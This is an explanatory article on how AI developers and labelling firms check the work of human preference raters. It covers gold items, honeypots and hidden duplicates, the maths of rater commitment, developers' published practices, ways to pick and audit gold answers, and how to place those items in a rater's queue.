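# Gold Items, Honeypots and Hidden Duplicates for Monitoring Preference Raters

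## What planted items are and what they measure

A preference rater is a person paid to say which of two or more AI responses is better. Companies that build AI assistants hire raters, often through a data-labelling firm, for post-training. This stage turns a model that can continue any text into an assistant that follows instructions. The rater reads a prompt and the responses to it, judges them against written guidelines and records a choice. Many projects also ask how strong the preference is. Meta's raters for Llama 3 had four grades, from "significantly better" to "marginally better", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, had three grades in each direction and could also say that neither response was valid.

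Developers collect too many of these choices to check each one. One remedy is to plant test items in the rater's queue. Some are comparisons whose answer the project team has fixed in advance, and these are used to estimate the rater's accuracy. Others are comparisons the rater has judged before, and these are used to estimate self-consistency.

### From choices to a trained assistant

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the choices to train a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices:

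P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In an early OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed raters four responses at a time and used 60,000 human judgements for summarisation. Their language model then wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning shifted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. Under both methods, each choice shifts the system towards the response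 the rater picked, so a random choice is as likely to shift it in the wrong direction as the right one.

Checking raters' work is hard because a preference seldom has a true answer to compare it with. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A rater who disagrees with an inspector may therefore have done nothing wrong. It is also hard to tell from the finished assistant which raters were careless, because developers pool the work of many raters and often add data from other sources.

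Inspection by experts also takes a lot of work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many judgements an ideal inspector would have to examine to tell a diligent rater from a careless one, even if the inspector knew what share of people would prefer each response. The number was between 100 and 500 on three of four preference datasets, and much lower on the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner. For a rater who makes 1,000 judgements a week, a weekly check would mean re-examining a few hundred of them. They observe that a company with the budget for that could have the experts do the rating instead.

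### One rater's queue

In an invented example, a rater opens a batch of eight comparisons. The first prompt asks for a packing list for a week in Norway, and both responses are serviceable. The second asks for help with a condolence note. One draft is warm and rather long, the other is short and formal, and the rater picks the short one. The third concerns a spreadsheet formula. The fourth asks for a summary of a news article, and one of the two summaries includes a casualty figure that isn't in the article. The guidelines put accuracy ahead of style, so the project team decided beforehand that the other summary should win. The fifth, sixth and eighth comparisons are ordinary, but the seventh is the condolence note again, and this time the rater picks the warm draft.

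The news summary is a gold item, a comparison with an answer fixed in advance that the team uses to score the rater. Gold items are also called golden questions, test questions or control questions. This one is also a honeypot, because it looks like ordinary work and the rater does not know that it counts towards a score. The second showing of the condolence note is a hidden duplicate. The team now knows whether the rater gave the fixed answer on the news summary, and that the rater changed their mind about the condolence note. The other five judgements go into the training data unchecked.

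Catch items are gold items built so that the correct answer is beyond debate. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper on the Community Alignment dataset, describes a prompt that requests an essay for a high school science project. Only one response is an essay, and the others are a recipe, a joke and a response about booking a Mediterranean cruise. An instructed check is even cruder. It contains an instruction to select a particular option, and it tests only whether the rater is reading.

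Gold accuracy is the share of gold items on which the rater gives the fixed answer. Repeat agreement is the share of hidden duplicates on which the rater makes the same choice both times. A rater who matches 18 of 20 gold items and repeats 15 of 20 choices has a gold accuracy of 90% and a repeat agreement of 75%.

A rater can have high repeat agreement and low gold accuracy, or the reverse. If the guidelines penalise padding but a rater believes that longer answers are better, the rater will choose the same padded response each time, with repeat agreement near 100%, and will miss every gold item where padding determines the correct answer. A rater who always clicks the left-hand response will also look perfectly consistent, as long as the duplicates keep their original order, and will match about half of the gold items by chance.

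Khan, in *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, describes a related problem from a project that transcribed calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Three annotators who all mishear a muffled word in the same way agree perfectly and are all wrong, so Khan's team hid three recordings with trusted answers in every batch of 30. One annotator who gives the same answer twice can likewise be wrong both times.

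Gold items tend to be clear cases, because a team can fix an answer in advance only where it can defend one. A rater might therefore match 19 of 20 gold items and still choose almost at random on close comparisons, the pairs on which careful raters split nearly evenly. Hidden duplicates drawn from ordinary work can reveal this inconsistency, but they cannot by themselves show the reason for it, because a conscientious rater may also waver between two responses of about equal merit.

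### The rater as a part-time coin-flipper

Inferring effort from these scores requires a model of what a rater does when not paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues use a very simple one, in which the rater judges an item carefully with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise flips a coin to choose an answer. They call η the commitment level, and the monitoring is meant to estimate it.

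In this model, if 70% of people would prefer response A, a careful rater picks A with probability 0.7, so even careful raters sometimes disagree with the majority. If gold items are so clear that every careful person chooses the same response, a rater with η = 0.8 judges 80 out of 100 carefully and gets them right, then guesses at random on the other 20 and gets about 10 right. The rater's gold accuracy is about 90%, even though they skipped a fifth of the work. A rater who never reads anything still scores about 50%.

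Duplicates follow a similar logic. A careful rater usually gives the same answer both times, while a rater who picks at random between two options does so only half the time. The model also allows for a careful rater honestly changing their mind.

The model assumes that η is the same for every item, regardless of its difficulty or when in a shift the rater sees it. It also doesn't cover raters who are careless but not random, such as one who always clicks left. A companion paper by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, includes an alternative that multiplies the difference between the two responses' scores by an attention level from 0 to 1 before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. At an attention level of one half, a rater picks the better response 88% of the time when the scores differ by four points, and 56% of the time when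 they differ by half a point. At full attention the figures are 98% and 62%. Because accuracy stays fairly high when the difference is large, a half-attentive rater can look respectable on easy gold items.

### Where the practice came from

Gold items come from crowdsourcing marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower, where customers could give small jobs, like tagging a picture, to many strangers. Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, attribute the need for checks to the workers' unknown and varied skills and motivations. When a task has a right answer, the customer can measure accuracy by comparing the worker's answer with the right one. The method was in the research literature by 2010. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a paper from that year by Callison-Burch and Dredze for tasks with known answers, and Liu, Cai and colleagues cite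 another by Le and co-authors for golden questions. Labelling companies also adopted the method. According to Khan, Appen hides test questions in its workers' queues and Scale runs benchmark tasks.

Hidden duplicates are based on a standard reliability test in survey research, which is to ask the same person a question more than once. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many Americans gave different answers when interviewers asked them the same policy questions two years apart, often as if they had no settled opinion.

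Researchers have recently raised the same suspicion about AI preference data. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical rater in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Part of the difference may be legitimate because the prompts were not identical. Planted duplicates rule out that explanation because they repeat the same item exactly.

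### What developers have disclosed

The oldest and most detailed description of planted items in a developer's paper is in an appendix by Ziegler and colleagues, who describe how Scale AI collected the labels for OpenAI's 2019 study. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labellers and collected comparisons on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these benchmark items with the real comparisons it gave to freelancers, and removed those who did badly on the benchmarks. Scale also kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability and varied the mix of benchmark and real items partly according to that estimate. The benchmark items used text from the original language model, so as training changed the model's writing, a worker could in principle tell them apart from the real items.

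Two of the researchers later labelled a sample of 100 comparisons for each of two tasks. They agreed with the hired labellers on roughly 40% of the four-way choices and with each other on roughly 60%. Gold items evidently did not bring the hired labellers up to the researchers' standard, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much worse the labels would have been without gold items.

OpenAI's next papers describe other safeguards. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), new labellers went through paid training and had to reach a minimum speed and level of agreement. During training, they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Afterwards, 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool so that labellers could be compared, and the researchers occasionally did the task themselves. Most batches also compared summaries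 from one early model with human-written ones, to detect drift in preferences over time. These checks resemble planted items, but the shared questions had no answers fixed in advance, and the drift check looked for a change in overall preference. The paper describes neither hidden gold items nor hidden duplicates.

For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second labeller often commented on the first one's work, and the first could reply. The paper's quality-control section mentions no planted items. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, emphasizes screening labellers during recruitment. Candidates ranked responses that researchers had also ranked, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, and took further tests on sensitive content. The section on selecting labellers describes no planted items.

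*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic chose not to filter workers on the quality of their labels. Its researchers instead spot-checked the workers' writing, on the conjecture that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. They concentrated on roughly 20 prolific workers, who produced about 80% of the data. Agreement between workers and researchers, measured afterwards, was about 63%, which the paper calls poor; chance agreement on two-way choices is 50%. This result gives little support to the conjecture, but it does not prove that the workers were careless, because the researchers had largely left them to apply their own idea of helpfulness.

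Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) report describes four entry tests for annotators. One had 31 questions on grading and ranking responses, and candidates passed if they matched the Meta team's answers on more than 26. These were known-answer questions, but candidates knew they were being tested and had not yet started the job, so anyone would have been careful. Content managers later reviewed annotations by hand. The report describes no planted items. For Llama 3, the passage on preference data mentions only "a quality analysis and human evaluation process", with feedback to annotators, and does not explain how it worked.

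The Community Alignment dataset paper describes its checks in more detail than most data papers of 2025. During a training phase, 9.4% of tasks were catch items like the science essay. The team removed anyone who failed two or more, and it held back each group of 500 raters from the main collection until the group had passed at least 85% of its catch items. In the main phase, raters instead explained 28% of their choices in writing, and auditors read a sample of the explanations. The team removed more than 350 people over the whole project.

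*HelpSteer3-Preference* relied on redundancy, with three to five people judging each comparison and the team keeping the three judgements that agreed most. This can discard an outlying judgement without showing whether the rater was careless or just held a minority view. *PLLuM* (2025) describes using recruitment tasks, training, individual reports and group debriefings for a Polish preference dataset.

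Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documentation of six model families and found little on how developers select and train annotators, and recent reports disclosed even less. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

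Liu, Cai and colleagues go further and write that current practice rests on an honour code or cumbersome expert checks. That is probably too strong for the whole industry. In 2019, according to Ziegler and colleagues, Scale was already spending extra human labour on quality-control questions and throwing away the work of weak labellers. The developers' papers are poor evidence either way, because the labelling company may run the checks without its customer seeing them. Ziegler and colleagues write of Scale's process that "None of these details are exposed to customers."

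## Deciding the right answer to a subjective comparison

A gold item is useful only if careful raters give its fixed answer more often than careless ones, and on a close comparison the two groups give it at nearly the same rate. Liu, Cai and colleagues reprint two responses from the HelpSteer dataset to a user who asks for the history of the bed. Both start with simple platforms or mats, mention medieval canopies and arrive at the adjustable bed. If a rater picks the second, the project team can't tell whether they read both responses carefully or read neither.

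### How little a close comparison reveals

Liu, Wang and colleagues work out the size of the problem for a common check, in which an expert judges the same item and the team counts how often the rater agrees. Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers the first response, and pₑ the chance that the expert does. A careful rater agrees with the expert when both pick the first response or both pick the second, which happens with probability p·pₑ + (1 − p)(1 − pₑ). A rater who flips a coin agrees half the time. For a rater with commitment level η, the average of the two simplifies to

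agreement = (1 + cη)/2, where c = 4(p − ½)(pₑ − ½)

The number c measures how strongly the rater and the expert lean the same way. It is 1 when both are certain to choose the same response, 0 when either has no preference, and negative when they lean in opposite directions. With p and pₑ both at 0.7, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who skips half the work agrees 54% of the time.

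| p | pₑ | c | Agreement at full care (η = 1) | Agreement at half care (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 58% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 90.5% | about 70% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.81 | 9.5% | about 30% |

A few dozen items are enough to detect a gap of twenty points but not a gap of four. Liu, Wang and colleagues also show that the error in an estimate of η shrinks at best in proportion to 1/(c√n), where n is the number of items. By that rule, a team needs about 26 times as many items at c = 0.16 as at c = 0.81 to reach the same precision. The last row of the table describes an item with the wrong answer on file, where raters score worse the more care they take.

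A gold item replaces an expert whose answer varies with a fixed answer, which amounts to setting pₑ to 1. Agreement becomes ½ + η(p − ½). On a pair that splits people 70 to 30, a fully careful rater now matches the answer 70% of the time and a half-careful one 60%, up from 58% and 54%. Three careful raters in ten still fail, because a project lead's decision doesn't make the pair any clearer to them.

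Annotators often disagree about which response is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets where several people had judged each pair. After setting aside cases where everyone's preference was slight, they found disagreement on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then coded the causes in a sample of the disagreements. Differing tastes in length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while factual or other errors contributed to 14% and 24%. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, and the responses are 356 and 53 words long. A team that draws gold items at random from its queue will collect many disputed pairs, so it has to look for clear ones or create them.

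### Votes from experts and from ordinary raters

The obvious way to find clear pairs is to show candidates to several experts and keep the ones they all agree on. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preferences only where they fit, used three annotators per item and kept only unanimous cases. It excluded examples such as a distinctive formatting style in a formal message, which one person might find readable and another improper.

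Unanimity among three people is weaker evidence of a clear answer than it seems. If a pair splits people 70 to 30, three independent judges still agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). Suppose half of a team's candidates split 70 to 30 and half split 95 to 5. Requiring unanimity keeps 37% of the first group and 86% of the second, so about three in ten of the resulting gold items are pairs that split people 70 to 30. More experts would help, but their time is expensive. They may also have similar preferences, particularly if the same manager trained them. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that someone then has to assess the experts.

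A large majority of ordinary raters is a safer guide to how people divide. If a team asks 20 people and requires at least 18 to agree, a pair that splits people 70/30 will pass only about 3.5% of the time. This requires 20 judgements per candidate pair, and many candidates fail, but a team can start with pairs that several people have already judged. When raters give scores, a team can instead reject items whose scores vary too much. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), a study in which people scored the quality of explanations, dropped every explanation whose scores had a standard deviation above 1.25, after some had received both a 1 and a 5.

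The votes must come from the same task that the raters will do, because an item that looks clear when people score responses separately may be contested in a side-by-side comparison. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators judge 720 pairs from an Anthropic dataset, both by scoring each response alone and by choosing between the two. The same two people judged each pair in both formats. The pairs they disagreed on in one format were mostly different from those they disagreed on in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. Few pairs were ambiguous in both formats, which is mildly encouraging.

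A majority vote also establishes only what most raters choose. A careful rater may disagree with the majority about style, and most raters may miss the same factual mistake.

### Letting a reward model pick the clear pairs

A reward model can search a whole queue for clear pairs at little cost. Liu, Cai and colleagues propose a short algorithm:

1. For each unlabelled pair, use the reward model's two scores and the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the probability that people prefer the first response.
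2. Take the distance of that probability from one half as the model's certainty.
3. Sort the pairs by certainty and keep the top n.

If one response leads by three points, the estimated probability is 95% and the certainty is 0.45. A lead of one point gives a certainty of 0.23. The chosen pairs look like the rest of the work because they come from the same queue. The researchers recommend that human experts then filter the candidates.

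To test the method, the researchers ran a reward model from Skywork on six preference datasets that already had labels. On most of them, the model's choice matched the label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Accuracy was clearly lower over all pairs, and two smaller reward models showed the same pattern. But the labels were not all direct human preferences. Those in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, and in the PKU safety data, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response and counted the safe one as preferred.

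A 90% match is also an average, and it can hide bad items. If 99% of people agreed with the model on four-fifths of the selected pairs, and only 55% agreed on the rest, the overall match would still be about 90%. Zhang and colleagues give some reason to worry about such a mixture. They tested whether the same Skywork model's certainty could separate pairs on which people disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. They measured the chance that the model was less certain about a contested pair than an agreed one. The model scored 0.494, while guessing would score 0.5. That result covers the whole range of certainty, and the top tenth may be cleaner, but it is a strong argument for keeping the human filter. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average did somewhat better, at 0.58 to 0.65.

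The method is also circular. If a reward model's most certain pairs become gold, the model helps select the test for the raters whose labels train it, and any bias it has picked up becomes part of the standard for the next round. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such biases by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. They asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature, then compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models and three general-purpose AI models acting as judges. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed with it in over 50% of cases on jargon and on vagueness. All four reward models were trained on Skywork's data collection, and one used the same base model as the Skywork model in the gold-selection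 test.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not look separately at the pairs on which the models were most certain, so we can't tell from their figures how many biased items would reach a gold set. If some did, a rater who marks down jargon would fail a few gold items and get less work, and the choices that remain in the training data would favour jargon a little more. A team can't simply correct for a known bias, because even its direction depends on the model. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model gave extra credit for wordiness, while newer ones can overcorrect and penalise it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other biases that researchers still find, such as favouring flattery or a particular answer position.

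Several models together are less erratic than one. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues ran eight highly ranked reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. All eight agreed with the recorded human choice on 37% of pairs, which would give a team plenty of candidates for gold items. However, models are often trained on the same public datasets, so the eight votes are not independent. Pooling votes is also much less reliable without a certainty filter. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), "gold" judgements pooled from three models matched human choices on only 74 of 100 pairs. Whichever way the pairs are selected, the people who do the final check should judge each pair before they see the model's answer, because otherwise they may just approve it.

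### Answers fixed by construction

A team can avoid both votes and models by building a pair in which one response is worse by design. The simplest way is to copy a good response and damage the copy, for example by deleting a step from a recipe, reversing the meaning of a sentence or pasting in an unrelated paragraph. Software can make many such pairs with little effort, and the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A pair of identical responses also works, with a tie as the right answer, if the interface offers that option.

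Researchers in machine translation have used damaged copies for years. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes planting degraded translations, known as "bad references", to identify unreliable crowd workers. The organisers of the 2026 WMT translation competition use the evaluation tool presented in *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), which has built-in attention checks. In *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025), every file of 44 items contained one good and one bad translation, plus a repeat of each. The researchers tested whether each rater's average scores for good and bad translations differed, and discarded the work of raters who showed no difference, which removed 14.6% of all rated items.

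Raters can give the wrong answer even when the damage is blatant. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, changed "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" to "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never" and showed annotators both versions at different times. Annotators who worked unaided scored the undamaged version higher in 86% of cases. A second group, professional translators, saw AI-suggested errors on their screens, but the researchers had left the damage out of those suggestions. They scored the undamaged version higher in 76% of cases. The two groups marked the damaged words in only 56% and 71% of cases, respectively. A side-by-side comparison should be easier, but a team would still be unwise to treat one missed item as proof that a rater wasn't reading.

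It is hard to choose how much to damage a response. An obvious defect, such as squirrels in a business email, tests only whether the rater has looked at the text, and it may reveal that the item is a test. A wrong date in the ninth paragraph can get past a conscientious rater who has an ordinary amount of time. People also disagree about whether some inserted changes make a response worse. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added flattery to a response, people chose the flattering version about half the time. Such a pair can serve as gold only if the guidelines tell raters to penalise flattery.

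If a language model produces the damaged copy and the original is left unchanged, the two may also differ in phrasing throughout, and the rater may react to that. To address this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and they compared the two rewritten versions.

The fixed answers should also vary from item to item. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) gave each rater five plainly harmless image items, such as a photo of an Irish dog made from a prompt for exactly that. The expected answer was always "Not at all harmful", so a rater who chose it for every item would have passed. The team had to check separately for raters who used that answer unusually often.

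### A checkable fact inside a matter of taste

Some comparisons contain one question with a right answer, even though the overall choice is subjective. The casualty figure in the earlier news-summary item is an example, and the guidelines made it decisive. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) used similar rules. Annotators saw a reference answer next to the two responses, and correctness came first. They could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were otherwise tied. They could also declare a tie or say they couldn't judge the item.

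Items like these are realistic, and a team can defend the answer by pointing to a document. But someone has to verify the fact and recheck it when it may have changed. The fact must also matter enough to decide the choice. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared pairs of answers that an AI judge had ranked for correctness. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. On the other 57, their preference matched the correctness ranking 41 times, or 72%. Some of the mismatches may be the AI judge's mistakes, but the result suggests that correctness does not reliably decide what people prefer unless the instructions say it should.

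A team can also score raters' answers to the factual question and leave their preferences unscored. The interface for *PrivacyAlign* (2026) asks annotators to tick which responses leak sensitive information before they state a preference. If they prefer the only response they marked as leaking, they see a warning, which they can dismiss. *PrivacyAlign* used the tick boxes to collect data and catch contradictions, but the same layout would suit gold items. The rater would have to spot a known leak but could still prefer the leaky response for some other reason. This would add work to every item, because tick boxes that appeared only on gold items would reveal which items were gold.

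### What clear items leave out

Whichever method a team uses, its gold items will be clear cases. These can detect inattention, gross misreading and ignorance of the guidelines, but they hardly test the ability to judge between two good responses, which may be what a developer is paying most for. The usual gold items don't require a rater to notice that one explanation suits a beginner better, or that an answer is too cautious to be helpful.

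The published evidence has the same gap. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared natural-looking gold items with instructed checks by measuring raters' quality on seven other comparisons, which they selected because a reward model gave the labelled answer a probability above 0.9. The experiment therefore can't show whether gold accuracy predicts good judgement on close pairs.

Adding harder items, which seems the natural remedy, can make an expert's taste the standard. If the lead reviewer likes short answers and marks the 53-word response to the necklace question as correct, raters who would have chosen the longer one learn to choose the shorter, or leave. The remaining raters' gold accuracy rises, but the data now repeats the reviewer's taste several hundred times, and no one could tell this from the scores.

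A developer can reasonably want short answers, but it is fair to raters to state that preference in the guidelines. A useful test for a proposed gold item is whether someone with only the guidelines and the two responses could work out the answer and name the rule behind it. If the justification is that experienced team members all feel that way, the item measures how closely a rater's judgment matches theirs. A small project may want to measure that, but it should not call the result accuracy.

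### Accepting more than one answer

A team can keep some harder items in its gold set by being less strict about what counts as correct. If raters give scores, the team can allow a margin of error. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) averaged five annotators' scores on 20 control samples and counted a worker as right for scoring within one point of that average on a five-point scale. By this measure, its workers scored between 76% and 93%. If raters compare responses, the team can accept "no preference" as well as the favoured response. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose the same option 59% of the time, and this rose to 81% when a "no preference" from either person counted as agreement.

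Accepting more than one answer also makes the test easier for careless raters to pass. If the correct score is 3 out of 5 and the margin is one point, a random click passes 60% of the time instead of 20%. If a comparison has three options and "no preference" is one of two that count as correct, a random click passes two times in three, and a rater who always chooses "no preference" never fails these items. Any team that accepts ties needs to track how often each rater chooses them.

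Another approach is to penalise only strong disagreement, so that a rater fails by calling the worse response "much better" but not by calling it "slightly better". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested its models only on "much better" judgements because people often reversed their slight preferences when asked again. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, annotators were three or four points apart on a five-point scale for about 13% of pairs. Excluding these pairs raised the tolerant measure of agreement from 81% to 93%, so most of the direct contradictions were in a small part of the data.

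This rule is a weak way to score individual raters. Someone who picks at random from five options will call the wrong response "much better" only one time in five, and so will pass 80% of the items. Someone who always answers "slightly better" will pass all of them. Strong disagreement is more useful for flagging cases for a person to review. *Whose View of Safety?* reviewed the work of raters with suspicious records by hand and checked whether each error was reasonable, for example because the rater had chosen "Unsure" or left a comment explaining the choice.

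### Auditing the gold

Some gold answers will be wrong however carefully a team chooses them, and others will become wrong when the facts or the guidelines change. An audit can use the formula from the start of this section to find them. Careful raters match the gold answer much more often than careless ones on a sound item, about as often on a contested item, and less often on an item with the wrong answer. The following procedure relies on that pattern.

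1. When the item is written, record the answer, the method that produced it and the guideline or document that supports it. An item with no entry under the last heading needs a large majority vote behind it.
2. Before the item goes live, have several people who did not write it judge it without seeing the answer. They should use the raters' own interface, with two extra options: "both good" and "both bad". Drop the item if they divide, or if they choose one of the extra options and raters won't have it.
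3. Once the item is in use, track its results among good raters, meaning those who do well on all the *other* gold items. The item under review must not help decide who counts as good.
4. Suspend the item from scoring when too many good raters miss it. If 95% of careful people should match the answer, three or more misses among the first ten good raters will occur by chance only about 1% of the time. In a set of 500 sound items, that rule raises about six false alarms.
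5. Compare good raters with weaker ones. If 65% of fully careful raters match the answer, the formula predicts about 58% for half-careful ones, and the item is too close to keep. If the figures are 15% and 33%, the answer on file is probably the wrong way round.
6. Ask fresh reviewers to judge the suspended item without seeing the answer and to explain their choice, and read any comments that raters left.

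The explanations matter because a missed item can have several causes. Yeh and colleagues looked at pairs where all eight reward models and a majority of three human reviewers disagreed with the original label. Of these pairs, 64% were simply mislabelled. In 18%, both responses were harmful, false or irrelevant, and in the other 18%, the question was highly subjective or people had applied different criteria or thresholds. If a team automatically reversed the answer whenever good raters missed an item, it would often replace one indefensible answer with another.

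If the answer was wrong, the team should correct it and recalculate the score of everyone who saw the item, including raters who have already lost work because of it. If the pair is close or both responses are bad, the team should retire the item and remove it from past scores. If reviewers applied different criteria, the team should add a clearer rule to the guidelines, and can reuse the item once raters have had time to learn the rule. If the answer is right but good raters missed a real, subtle error, the item is valuable in training, where raters can see the explanation, but using it as gold would penalise people for missing an error that the best raters also miss.

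This procedure can miss a bias that the gold items share. If every gold item favours short answers, the raters who count as good will be those who like short answers, and they will keep agreeing with the faulty items. The team should therefore periodically give a sample of its gold items to people who were not selected using them, such as new recruits who have read the guidelines but received no feedback on their choices.

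## Placing gold items and duplicates in the queue

Even sound gold items can give a misleading score if raters see them all in their first week or if the better response is usually on the left. A team therefore has to decide when raters will see each item and on which side the better response will appear.

### An entry test, a steady trickle or both

An entry test is a short run of gold items that newcomers must pass before they start paid work. According to Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*, the test on its labelling platform is as long as one page of ordinary work. People who fail get no pay and can never join that job. The test keeps the choices of people who can't do the task out of the training data, but it shows only what people can do when they know they are being tested.

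Gold items hidden in later work show how raters normally perform. HumanSignal's *Scaling AI Data Quality*, a guide from the maker of the annotation tool Label Studio, lists reasons quality drops after a good start, including tiredness, shortcuts and gradual changes in how people read the guidelines. An entry test comes too early to detect these. To support entry tests, the guide cites a 2016 study by a different Liu and co-authors, in which crowd workers' precision (the share of their labels that were right) rose from 0.50 to 0.77. That study combined the test with an interactive tutorial and feedback, so the test may account for only part of the gain.

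Most projects should use gold items both as an entry test and as hidden checks during regular work, with separate items for each. Scale AI's *Production Workflow* recommends at least five training tasks, which workers must pass to join, and at least 30 evaluation tasks, which look like any other work. HumanSignal's Label Studio can serve a set number of gold items at the start of a rater's queue and spread the rest through later work, which gives the team an early score without telling raters they are being tested.

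Whatever the plan, someone should work through the queue under a dummy account to check that the gold items appear, because some settings keep them out. On Appen, a job needs at least three more test questions than rows per page. A job with ten test questions and ten rows per page runs with no entry test and no gold items. Potato's *Quality Control Features*, a manual page for a text-annotation tool, warns that the tool's "training" setting for gold items loads the file but never shows an item to anyone.

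### What share of the queue

A team that uses more gold items gets a score sooner but collects fewer new comparisons for its money. Besides Potato and Appen, the labelling systems that publish a figure for how many to use include Scale AI (in an older help page, *Navigate Quality Lab*), the image-labelling tool CVAT, the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, and Khan's hotline project at the company Qure.ai.

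| System | Kind of work | Gold items in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Potato | Text labelling | 1 every 20 items, or every 25 in a fuller example |
| Appen | Various | 1 on each page of up to 19 items, 2 on a page of 20–29 |
| Scale AI | Various | 1 in 10, as an example |
| CVAT | Image labelling | 2 added to each job of 20 images, as an example |
| Khan | Transcribing and translating calls | 3 in each batch of 30 recordings |
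| Toloka | Crowdsourced tasks | 30% rated good, anything lower rated low |

These are product settings and rules of thumb, and none is specific to preference rating. Toloka's criteria also vary with the type of task. A share of 30% may suit tasks that take a few seconds each. For someone who judges 400 pairs a week at five minutes each, it would take up ten hours a week, so 5–10% is a more realistic starting point.

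The size of the gold pool is different from the share of gold items in each rater's queue. CVAT's *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots* suggests putting 5–15% of a dataset's images in the pool, while Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50–100 test questions per job. Appen shows each question to a person only once, so at 20 gold items a week, a pool of 100 would last a rater five weeks. After that, the team must add items, stop the rater's work or let it continue unmonitored. Scale AI had an option to repeat old items, but a rater may recognise them.

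The share of gold items also determines how long a careless newcomer goes unnoticed. Potato's basic example evaluates an annotator after ten gold items. If one item in 20 is gold, the annotator will have completed 200 items by then, including 190 ordinary ones that they may have done badly.

### Random or fixed positions

Potato places gold items at a fixed interval, so a rater who works out that every twentieth item is gold can judge those items carefully and skim the 19 in between. For attention checks, Potato also offers a random option that gives each item a 10% chance of being a check.

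Placing gold items purely at random makes them hard to predict, but some raters will see many more than others. If each item has a 5% chance of being gold, a rater who judges 400 comparisons will see 20 gold items on average, but about one rater in 20 will see 11 or fewer, or 29 or more. A better method is to divide the queue into blocks of 20 and put one gold item at a random place in each. Every rater who judges 400 comparisons then sees 20 gold items, and knowing the rate doesn't tell a rater which items are gold. Appen's rule of one test question per page has much the same effect, as long as the question's position on the page varies.

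Blocks also spread the gold items over the working day. Suppose a rater judges 80 comparisons a day, the first 60 carefully and the last 20 by flipping a coin. If all the gold items are clear and come in the morning, the rater scores 100%. If they are spread evenly, the rater scores about 88%, and the misses all come late in the day. Label Studio serves its later gold items according to the project's general task order, so they could end up bunched if a team uploads them together and serves tasks in upload order.

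### Matching ordinary work

Gold items should resemble the rest of a rater's work, so that raters can't spot them and the scores reflect how they do that work. Appen advises customers to make test questions indistinguishable from other items. In its newer system, customers can create test questions only from items already in the project, according to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*.

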